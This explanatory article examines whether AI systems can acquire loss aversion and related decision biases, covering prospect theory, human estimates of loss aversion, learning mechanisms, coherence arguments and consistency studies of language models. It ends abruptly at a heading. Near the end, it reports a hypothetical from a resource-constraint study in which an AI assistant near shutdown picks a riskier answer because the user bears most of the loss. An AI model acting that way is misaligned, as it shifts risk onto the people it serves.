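# Whether AI systems can acquire loss aversion and other human-like decision biases from training

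## What the claim says and how loss aversion is measured

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Psychologists and economists have studied it in people since the 1970s, mostly by offering them gambles. It is one of many decision biases, which are systematic ways that choices depart from a stated standard. The standard is usually expected value (the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability) or making the same choice when the same options are described in different but equivalent ways. The claim is that AI systems can acquire such biases through training, even though no engineer wrote a rule to produce them. For example, a language model, which learns by predicting text, might turn down bets that would make money on average, or choose differently when someone rewords a gain as a loss.

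A bias can be called "spontaneous" in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, nobody designed the bias into the system, though the system may have copied it from human data. In the strong sense, the bias arises even though the training data contain no human choices or descriptions of them. A chatbot that refuses a favourable coin toss can support only the weak claim, because its training text includes many examples of people refusing such bets and psychology papers explaining why. Support for the strong claim has to come from systems trained without such material, such as simulated learners or a network trained only on arithmetic. The distinction matters for removing a bias, because cleaner data might eliminate one that was copied, but one that optimisation itself favours would develop again.

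### The value function

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options, rather than how they should. The theory assumes that people judge an outcome by how much they gain or lose relative to a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrated this with a $20 bet on a coin toss. Someone who thought in terms of total wealth W would compare W with an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. Kahneman and Tversky considered this psychologically unrealistic, because people facing small sums usually think of winning, losing or staying where they are.

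The version that most later work uses comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. It assigns a subjective value v to each change x from the reference point:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The factor λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. At λ = 1 there is no loss aversion, and above 1 losses count for more than equal gains. The exponents α and β are normally below 1, which produces diminishing sensitivity, so the difference between $0 and $100 matters more than the difference between $1,000 and $1,100. For gains, this curvature favours a sure amount over a gamble. For losses, it favours the gamble, because the second half of a large loss hurts less than the first. When Tversky and Kahneman fitted the model to the choices of 25 graduate students, the median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

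People also distort probabilities, and the theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For a simple chance of one gain, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains. The form for losses is the same, with a median parameter of 0.69. At these values a 1% chance of a gain carries a weight of about 5.5%, an even chance about 42% and a 99% chance about 91%. The students' valuations followed this pattern. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its expected value, but an even chance of $200 at only $76. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers and found the average pattern in line with diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities.

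The $76 valuation shows risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. Nobody in that problem could lose anything, so λ did not affect the valuation. Risk aversion and loss aversion both lead people to refuse bets, and people who loosely call AI systems "cautious" often confuse the two.

### A coin that wins $6 or loses $5

Suppose a fair coin pays $6 on tails and costs $5 on heads, and the chooser may decline and get nothing. The expected value is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = $0.50, so a chooser who maximises expected value accepts. Now add loss aversion but keep everything else simple, with exponents of 1 and undistorted probabilities. The bet is then worth

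0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × λ × 5 = 3 − 2.5λ

At λ = 2.25 this comes to about −2.6, so the chooser declines. The chooser switches from accepting to declining at λ = 1.2, where the gain and the weighted loss balance.

The threshold of 1.2 assumes the simple model. With Tversky and Kahneman's median exponents and probability weights, it falls to about 1.09, mostly because their weighting function gives a 50% chance of winning less weight (0.42) than a 50% chance of losing (0.45). The minimum λ inferred from the same refusal therefore depends on the model, so estimates of λ are comparable only when researchers fitted similar models.

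One refusal gives only a lower bound on λ, so experimenters vary the amounts to find where the chooser switches. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, a study of language models, fixed the gain at $6 and raised the loss a dollar at a time. A chooser who accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 loss has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and Yechiam and Tarabeih recorded the midpoint, 1.35. Tversky and Kahneman instead fixed the loss and asked how large the gain had to be. The median student wanted a gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

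Those answers could still reflect a strong dislike of risk in general. To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning that prize as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median answer was $112, so a loss $30 larger required a prize $62 larger, a ratio of about two to one. They then added $70 to all the fixed amounts, so that the students compared an even chance of winning $50 or $120 with an even chance of winning $20 or some larger prize. The median answer was now $149, so a prize $29 larger made up for lowering the smaller amount by $30. General risk aversion strong enough to explain the first ratio should have appeared in the second problem too, but it nearly vanished once no outcome was a loss.

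The same check works for the $6 coin. Adding $5 to every outcome turns it into a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $11 or nothing. Someone who refuses the coin but takes the shifted gamble is treating losses differently from gains, while someone who refuses both may just dislike risk.

Whether refusing the coin flip is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Yechiam and Tarabeih call loss aversion a bias because, objectively, losing a sum and gaining the same sum should have equal and opposite effects, especially when the stakes are small and the loss or gain has no further consequences. Losing $5 rarely has such consequences, but losing $500 could make someone miss the rent. For that person, the loss does more harm than a $500 gain does good, so weighing it more heavily is not an error.

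### The same outcomes described twice

A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes what people choose. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper gives a well-known example in a pair of problems. In one, the chooser has just received 1,000 and picks between options A and B. In the other, the chooser has received 2,000 and picks between C and D.

| Option | Received first | What the option adds or takes | Where the chooser ends up |
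|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Even chance of winning 1,000 or nothing | Even chance of 2,000 or 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | Wins 500 for certain | 1,500 |
| C | 2,000 | Even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing | Even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 |
| D | 2,000 | Loses 500 for certain | 1,500 |

A and C are the same gamble in terms of final amounts, and B and D are the same sure amount. Most people choose the sure amount, B, in the gain version and the gamble, C, in the loss version. Someone who looked only at final amounts would make the same choice both times. People choose differently because they treat the money they have already received as the new reference point and judge what follows as a gain or a loss from there.

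This pair of choices does not measure loss aversion. As Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, λ cancels when every outcome is a loss. In the choice between C and D, it multiplies both sides, so doubling it changes nothing. The choices depend on the curvature of the value function and on probability weighting. With an exponent of 0.88, a loss of 500 feels about 54% as bad as a loss of 1,000, but the even chance of losing 1,000 carries a weight of only 45%, so the gamble looks better. For gains, 500 is likewise worth about 54% as much as 1,000, but the even chance carries a weight of 42%, so the sure amount looks better. Someone with a λ of 1 would still pick B and then C. Estimating λ requires mixed gambles, which have both a possible gain and a possible loss.

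In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models this pair of problems along with other classic ones. A model that picks B and then C shows a framing effect, but its λ remains unknown.

### How loss averse people are

A claim that an AI system has "human-like" loss aversion needs a human figure for comparison, and researchers disagree about that figure. The commonly cited loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 comes from Tversky and Kahneman's study of 25 students, who received a flat fee regardless of their choices. In *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, Collins quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam's observation that the founding 1979 paper argued strongly for loss aversion without reporting an experiment on it.

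*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to estimate λ. It combines 607 estimates from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017, and reports a mean λ of 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In the 2021 working paper version, about 94% of the raw estimates were above 1. The distribution has a long upper tail, and the median was only 1.69.

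Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used only experiments on mixed gambles for which they could get the original data, and refitted a single version of prospect theory to all of them instead of averaging published numbers. This removes differences that come from each team's choice of model, but leaves a much smaller sample. The average λ across 19 estimates from 17 articles was 1.31. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, note that the lower confidence bound on that average was 1.1 and that only six of the 19 estimates showed significant loss aversion. In 2025 Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the Brown data, keeping only lotteries in which gains and losses were of equal size and came in no particular order. Yechiam and Tarabeih report that the mean λ in this analysis was 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

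Equal sizes matter because many experiments offer larger gains than losses, and people may judge an amount by its rank among those they have recently seen. If gains in a session run up to $40 and losses only up to $20, a $15 loss is among the larger losses, while a $15 gain is in the lower half of the gains. A person who judged by rank alone would look loss averse without having any fixed distaste for losses. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, a reply to André and De Langhe (2020), even argues that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

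Zeif and Yechiam tested how task design affects measured loss aversion. They repeated an earlier team's online tasks and found the same loss aversion. Then they made gains and losses symmetric, put them in random order and removed the advantage of leaving things as they were. In five studies with 2,001 participants, loss aversion disappeared for small amounts. It was faint for losses averaging $40 (λ = 1.16) and clearer at $100 (λ = 1.54). *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* instead reports significant loss aversion at both small and high stakes, with an overall λ between 1.25 and 1.45 and only a slight, usually insignificant, decrease at small stakes.

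Part of the spread also comes from how λ is defined. Brown and colleagues list several definitions in use, including the ratio of the value of a one-unit loss to that of a one-unit gain, and the ratio of the value function's slopes for losses and gains at the reference point. If the exponents for gains (α) and losses (β) differ, λ also changes with the currency unit. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.9, a λ of 2.25 in dollars becomes about 1.42 when the same person's choices are written in cents.

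Most of this evidence puts the human average above 1, and the more carefully balanced studies tend to put it well below 2. The lowest figures come largely from Yechiam and co-authors, so they are weaker evidence than they would be if several independent groups had found them. The estimates differ enough to change whether an AI system's choice counts as humanlike. In the simple version of the $6 coin bet, a chooser accepts if λ is below 1.2 and refuses if it is above. The averages from Brown and colleagues and from Walasek, Mullett and Stewart are both above 1.2, while the estimate of 1.07 is below it. A language model that accepted the bet would be unlike people by the first two estimates but like them by the third.

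### Where training could introduce a bias

Developers train a language model in stages, and people influence the model in more than one of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them written by people. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage in almost any voice but does not reliably act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It often begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, the developer trains a separate model to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the separate model rates highly. Developers also train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and are rewarded for correct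 answers.

A bias in a finished assistant could have entered at any of these points. Bini and colleagues found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and they conjecture that RLHF is partly responsible. But they compared released models, which differ in size and data as well as in post-training, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Doing that requires comparing models from different stages of the same training run.

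The most obvious way for a model to acquire human-like decision biases is by copying people. A model that learns to predict what people write will also learn to predict their choices, and may make the same choices itself when asked to decide.

Training with rewards can also favour a bias without any human examples to imitate. If running out of food or money ends the game, an agent may do best by guarding against losses more than the expected value of each bet alone would justify.

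The remaining route is limited computation. A system that can represent values only coarsely or with noise has to concentrate its precision where it helps most. Under some conditions, the best way to do this distorts choices in ways that resemble human biases.

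## Arguments from theory for and against

Theorists have described several ways a learner can come to avoid losses or risks without copying anyone. Four are simple enough to work through by hand, but not all of them produce loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's check, which adds the same amount to every outcome so that nothing is a loss, shows which ones do.

### Learning more from bad surprises

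Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards. Many such systems keep a running estimate V of what an option is worth. After each reward r, the system moves V towards r by a fraction of the gap between them, called the learning rate. If the rate is the same whether r is above or below V, V settles around the average reward. The rate can also differ between the two cases, with a⁺ used when r is above V and a⁻ when r is below it.

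Take a fair gamble that pays +1 or −1. A win raises V by a⁺(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by a⁻(1 + V). V stops drifting when these balance:

a⁺(1 − V) = a⁻(1 + V), so V = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻)

With equal learning rates, V is 0, the true average. If the rate for bad surprises is twice the rate for good ones, V is −1/3, and the learner prefers doing nothing to taking a gamble whose average payoff is 0. For example, with rates of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, a win of 1 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.1. A loss of 1 then lowers it by 0.2 × 1.1, to −0.12, which is below where it started.

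Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, proved that estimates of this kind converge for a broad class of learning rules, including when an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. The proof requires that the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and that an agent choosing its own actions never stops trying any of them. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, connected the limit to Faruk Gul's 1991 economic model of disappointment aversion. In that model, people judge outcomes against the value they put on the gamble beforehand, and shortfalls count for more than pleasant surprises. Bellini and colleagues also give an equivalent description in which the chooser acts as if an opponent had raised the odds of the disappointing outcomes. In the ±1 gamble, doubling the odds of losing gives a two-thirds chance of −1 and a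 one-third chance of +1, which again averages −1/3.

Beggs describes such a learner as consistent with loss aversion, because results below its prediction weigh more than results above it. But the reference point is the learner's own estimate, which moves with the payoffs. If 5 is added to both outcomes of a gamble that wins or loses 1, the learner values the resulting even chance of 6 or 4 at about 4.67, so it still prefers a sure 5. It values an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5 at about −$1.33 and refuses it. When $5 is added to each outcome, it values the even chance of $11 or nothing at about $3.67 and still prefers a certain $5. The learner is also cautious when every outcome is a loss. It prefers a certain loss of 5 to an even chance of losing 4 or 6, whereas people often gamble when facing only losses. Unequal learning rates therefore produce risk aversion, not loss aversion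 in the usual sense.

Unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises themselves need an explanation. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that reproduced several patterns from prospect theory, but only after choosing suitable functions for how the agents respond to rewards. This shows that agents can produce the patterns, but not that they would do so without that choice. The asymmetry can also go in either direction. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) uses a higher rate for bad surprises to account for pessimism and risk aversion in depressed people. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), however, fitted separate rates to a language model and to human participants, and found that both responded more strongly to good surprises. If the rate for good surprises is twice the rate for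 bad ones, the learner comes to value a gamble with equal chances of +1 and −1 at +1/3, and so seeks risk.

### Giving up after a bad result

A learner that adjusts its estimates at the same rate after good and bad surprises can still end up too pessimistic if those estimates affect what it tries next. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The learner corrects its overestimates because it keeps choosing those options, but it avoids options it underestimates and so never collects the results that would correct the error.

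Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a learner can come to underestimate an option without giving up on it entirely. In the main example, an option's payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is not. Suppose the first two results average +1. Ten further results, which should average zero, pull the final estimate down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single extra result pulls the estimate only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later results correct the bad ones less. Across all learners the mean estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of them finish below zero, although each one has simply averaged what it saw.

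More careful reasoning helps only partly. A Bayesian learner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and allows for the size of its sample, so its estimates are right on average across many options. But Denrell proves that when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, most such learners still end up with estimates below the prior average, balanced by a minority with high estimates.

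The hot stove effect produces behaviour that looks like risk aversion. In Denrell's example, raising the standard deviation of an option's payoffs from 1 to 5 changes the average error from −0.141 to −0.705, so the learner avoids the most variable options most. The effect does not depend on losses as such, since adding 5 to every payoff, and to whatever the learner compares the option with, changes nothing. It can reverse when bad results are rare. For example, an option that pays +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise averages zero, but nine in ten learners like it after their first try.

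Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. Engineers often make an agent try random actions occasionally, which serves a similar purpose. In Denrell's model, the error also fades as samples accumulate. The effect concerns options that a learner has to discover by trying them, so it cannot explain why a language model would refuse the $6 coin after reading the exact odds and payoffs.

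### Losses that end the episode

In many training environments, a large enough loss ends the episode, as when a game character dies or a trading account runs out. The agent then loses the stake and everything it would have earned later. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of an immediate one. If V is the value of carrying on, then V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. A gamble with an even chance of ending the episode reduces the agent's expected future reward by 5, so the agent should refuse it unless the prize makes up for that loss.

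Now offer it the coin that wins 6 or loses 5, and let the loss also end the episode. Accepting is worth

0.5 × (6 + 10) + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.5

while refusing is worth 10. The prize would have to reach 15 before accepting made sense. An observer who saw only the payoffs would infer a λ of 15/5 = 3, higher than most estimates for people, even though the agent is maximising expected reward and has no bias. A longer horizon makes the illusion stronger. With a discount factor of 0.99 the future is worth 100, the prize has to reach 105, and the apparent λ is 21.

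This agent passes the check for loss aversion because it refuses the gamble when one outcome is a loss but accepts it when every outcome is raised by 5. After that increase, the worst result is zero, so no outcome ends the episode. The agent then takes an even chance of 11 or zero over a sure 5, because the gamble pays 5.5 on average.

The agent's reference point, though, is the level at which the episode ends, which may be far from what it currently holds. An agent with 1,000 in reserve has no reason to refuse the coin flip, and one close to ruin may have good reason to gamble. If it holds 6 and needs 10 by nightfall, a sure gain of 2 is useless, while an even chance of gaining 4 saves it half the time. In the evolutionary model described in *Risk attitudes in a changing environment*, the best strategy can be a more elaborate mix of caution and gambling that matches the pattern prospect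 theory describes in people. This happens when conditions vary at random but good and bad spells tend to last.

Refusing a gamble is a bias only if the agent keeps doing it where losses don't bring the end of the episode closer. This might happen if every loss in training did bring the end closer, because "avoid losses" and "avoid endings" would then earn the same reward, and training would not favor either one. Experiments on simulated agents can test which rule they learn. The argument does not apply to the pretraining of language models, because a wrong guess about one word does not stop the model from guessing the next.

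### Coding amounts by rank or with limited precision

In *Decision by sampling*, Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) proposed that people judge an amount by its rank among a handful of similar amounts recalled from memory, not on an internal scale of value. If someone recalls losses of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 300, a loss of 50 is larger than four of the five and scores 0.8. If the same person recalls gains of 20, 40, 200, 1,000 and 2,000, a gain of 50 is larger than two of the five and scores 0.4, so a loss of this size counts twice as much as an equal gain.

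The asymmetry between losses and gains comes from what the person has experienced. Exploring Economics' *Decisions by sampling* explains that people pay for food, bills and shopping far more often than they receive similar sums, so their bank statements show many more small debits than small credits. *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, 2009) derives prospect theory's description of choice from the real-world distribution of risks and rewards in this way.

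Rank coding produces loss aversion because it ranks losses and gains on separate scales. It also produces risk aversion. In the example, a gain of 100 scores no higher than a gain of 50, so the same person prefers a sure gain of 50 to an even chance of gaining 100. Both tendencies can vary. A loss of 250 scores 0.8 and a gain of 250 scores 0.6, a ratio of only 1.33, and someone who remembered many small gains and a few large losses would weigh gains more heavily than losses.

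In a 2015 experiment, Walasek and Stewart tried to confirm that rank coding is the source of loss aversion. They varied the range of gains and losses in a series of bets and reported that loss aversion could disappear or reverse. André and de Langhe, in *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, object that the results are not evidence for rank coding, because the experiment estimated loss aversion from different bets in different conditions. *Loss aversion does disappear and reverse*, a reply, concedes that the loss aversion parameter λ does not differ between conditions on the bets they share, but defends the broader conclusion. Rank coding remains a plausible account of loss aversion in people, but it lacks the experimental support it once seemed to have.

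The economist Michael Woodford and co-authors have argued that some human attitudes to risk come from representing amounts with noise and choosing as well as that noise allows. Suppose a system reads amounts imperfectly and most amounts are around 50, so it estimates each one as halfway between its reading and 50. It treats 100 as 75, values an even chance of 100 at 37.5, and therefore prefers a sure 50. With losses, the same estimates make it prefer the gamble to a sure loss of 50. This kind of noise bends the value curve without making losses weigh more than gains, because a gain of 50 and a loss of 50 still cancel exactly and λ is 1. *Learning Explanation of Prospect Theory*, a summary of a 2015 paper by Denrell, derives a similar curve from an algorithm designed to predict accurately when some observations are unreliable.

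These accounts belong to a research programme called resource rationality. Its premise, as Ho and Griffiths (2021) summarise it in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, is that agents maximise expected utility subject to computational costs and cognitive limits. AI systems also have limits, but these need not be the same as a person's. And if a language model ranked amounts by comparing them with those it had read about, any resulting bias would be spontaneous only in the weak sense, because it would come from the record of human spending.

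### Why training might remove the bias

Other theorists expect training to work in the opposite direction, because inconsistent choices can cost money. Suppose someone who makes the usual choices in Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems holds the gamble that leaves them with 1,000 or 2,000. A trader describes the outcomes as gains on top of 1,000, and the person pays 10 to swap the gamble for a sure 1,500. The trader then describes the same outcomes as losses from 2,000, and the person pays another 10 to swap back. They now have the original gamble and are 20 poorer. Both swaps look worth the fee under the median parameters estimated from Tversky and Kahneman's students, and the trader can repeat them, which philosophers call a money pump.

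In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out the general argument in order to criticise it. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is like expected value, but it measures each outcome by how desirable it is to the agent instead of by its amount in money.

- Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them.
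- Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence means that mixing two options with the same chance of some third option does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity means that the agent will risk something bad for something better if the risk is small enough.

One argument against capable AI systems being loss-averse is that someone could exploit an agent that violated any axiom of expected utility theory. Developers, competition and AI-assisted research all push systems towards competence, and an easily exploited system is not competent. Capable AI systems should therefore end up maximising expected utility, so they would not judge gains and losses from a reference point that changes with how a choice is described.

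Even if that is right, an agent can still be loss averse. Suppose an agent counts each dollar below a total of $1,000 as 2.25 times as important as a dollar above it. With exactly $1,000, it refuses the coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5, and with $1,100 it accepts. It satisfies all four axioms, and its reference point stays at $1,000 however the options are described, so the trader's redescriptions don't change its choices. The money-pump argument therefore counts against framing effects and shifting reference points, but not against giving losses extra weight.

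Refusing the coin does cost the agent about $50 over a hundred offers, so training that rewarded it for money would tend to remove the refusal over time. But this is a separate and narrower argument, since it applies only where the reward is money, or something proportional to it, and where the agent meets enough such bets for the cost to show. As Bales notes in explaining the theory, utilities are not sums of money, so maximising expected utility does not commit an agent to accepting every bet with a positive expected monetary value.

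### What training would and would not correct

Bales doubts that training would make a system fully immune even to money pumps. Immunity benefits an agent only if it meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. People who cheat others mostly use lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Consistency also takes effort that developers could spend on something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail.

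Institutions under heavy competitive pressure can also have inconsistent preferences. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every member's preferences are consistent. Firms have survived with this flaw, so it presumably does little harm or has advantages. Bales also cites earlier research in which many animals satisfied the axioms at least approximately while people violated them in various ways, which counts against the idea that greater intelligence always brings greater consistency.

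Continuity, one of the four axioms, has no proper money pump. An agent that refused any chance of ending its episode, however small, would violate continuity. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. A single such payment may be foolish, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because it buys real protection.

Bales accepts only the weaker claim that training probably pushes systems closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This implies that training corrects the decision biases it penalises. An agent that always refuses a kind of bet may never receive the rewards that would remove its bias, a problem known as the hot stove effect. Where losses end the episode, the rewards favour refusal. In pretraining, a language model lowers its error by predicting people's refusals,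 whether or not refusing was a good decision. The pressure that the exploitation argument relies on can begin only in post-training, and only if developers reward good decisions.

### Thornley's criticism of coherence arguments

Some writers on AI safety make a stronger version of the exploitation argument. They cite "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by its own lights than another it could have chosen. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four axioms. That theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed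 losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pump arguments have premises that someone can reject, and Thornley rejects one in the argument for completeness. Suppose a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg, they have a gap in their preferences rather than being indifferent. A trader could try to exploit the gap by getting them to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley points out that the person can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided their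 strict preferences are transitive and they can see the trades coming.

That proviso makes the reply less helpful for a chooser prone to framing effects. In the trades between the gamble and the sure 1,500, the policy would block the second swap, because that swap would leave the chooser with the original gamble and less money. But the chooser prefers to swap at that moment, so following the policy means overriding a current preference. Thornley's reply shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be stable, but it does not show this for an agent whose preferences reverse with the wording. Memory and a rule would still protect such an agent from the money pump.

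Bales leaves the matter open but suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues side with Thornley and add that developers could deliberately build tools whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit a single utility function. If so, the consistency of future systems depends partly on what people choose to build.

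### Consistency in larger models

The theoretical dispute doesn't settle how consistent trained models are in practice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility plus random variation, and checked how well it predicted the choices. Its predictions were more accurate for larger language models. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a language model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

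Later studies confirm part of this but raise doubts about the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. But it reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they preferred instead of observing what they did, and cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency when models acted.

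The remaining inconsistencies also have a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Every combination of model and dataset violated the condition more than random variation around a single ranking could explain. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise found that models' moral judgments often fitted no single ordering. Despite these findings, a single ranking can still predict most choices correctly, with systematic errors in the rest.

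None of these tests measures loss aversion. An agent whose utility function has a fixed kink at $1,000 would produce no preference cycles and would value lotteries exactly as expected utility requires. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over some of the effects of presentation. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would look indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between financial portfolios were almost perfectly transitive, with scores from 0.957 to 1.000, but that some of them chose between nearly identical portfolios largely by position, which averaging over both orders can hide.

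Larger models tend to have more consistent preferences, but this trend does not show that they became consistent because inconsistency put them at a disadvantage. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models also resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Learning to copy the same texts better could make a model's preferences both more consistent and more human-like.

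Mazeika and colleagues' own results on delayed rewards fit that possibility. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. Someone who discounts exponentially, by the same proportion each month, never changes their mind about two future payments just because time passes. People tend to discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently, which can reverse a choice. If money t months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value, $1,000 today beats $1,200 in three months, which is worth about $923. If both payments are moved two years further off, the $1,200 is worth more, at about $324 compared with $294. Someone who agreed to wait would change their mind once the first payment came due. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better and the exponential curve fitted them worse, so this human inconsistency increased with scale while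 cycles became rarer.

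## Simulated agents that learn or evolve

Simulated agents can test the strong claim directly because they learn or evolve without data on human choices. Some learn by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. Others inherit fixed tendencies, and a program copies the more successful agents into the next generation, as in natural selection. Several experiments with such agents have produced choices that resemble human biases, but most of those biases are attitudes to risk, and hardly any of the experiments could have detected loss aversion.

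### Agents that can run out

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied agents whose losses can end the episode. The agent holds a number of points, and its reward at each step is the change in that number. If the number falls to zero, the agent receives a penalty and no further rewards. In one setting, a safe action adds 1 point, while a risky one has a 65% chance of adding 24 and a 35% chance of removing 30. The risky action gains 5.1 points on average, but the best policy is to choose the safe action while a single loss would end the episode.

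In another setting, both actions lose points on average. The safe one always removes 16, while the risky one has a 40% chance of adding 30 and a 60% chance of removing 50, an average loss of 18. Here the best policy is to gamble when the agent has 16 points or fewer, because the safe action would be certain to eliminate it. Chen calculated the best policies for 495 settings and trained agents by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The learned values closely matched the calculated ones, with correlations of 0.98 when points tended to grow and 1.00 when they tended to shrink.

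Caution in good conditions and gambling in bad ones resembles the pattern prospect theory describes. Chen also computed a "loss sensitivity", the fall in the agent's future prospects after a loss divided by the rise after a win. Far from zero, this ratio settles at about 2.23 in the first setting, very close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. Chen's formula gives about 2.14 even if wins and losses are the same size.

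The resemblance to 2.25 is misleading, and Chen warns against reading 2.23 as an estimate of the psychological λ. A person with a λ of 2.23 and no other distortions would value the risky action at 0.65 × 24 − 0.35 × 2.23 × 30, or about −7.8, and refuse it. Chen's agent accepts it whenever the agent is far enough from zero, because one win or loss then barely changes its future prospects. The agent is risk averse near ruin but does not weight losses more heavily in general.

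The possibility of running out of a resource can also make an agent reckless. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, describe an AI assistant that must stop if a user's satisfaction score reaches zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 to the score and a 10% chance of removing 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of removing 100, for an average gain of 4.5. With a score of 10 and one round left, the assistant cannot lose more than 10 either way. Its average gain becomes 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it picks the detailed answer. The assistant takes this gamble without any built-in preference for risk, because someone else would bear most of the loss.

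### Mice and a robot predator

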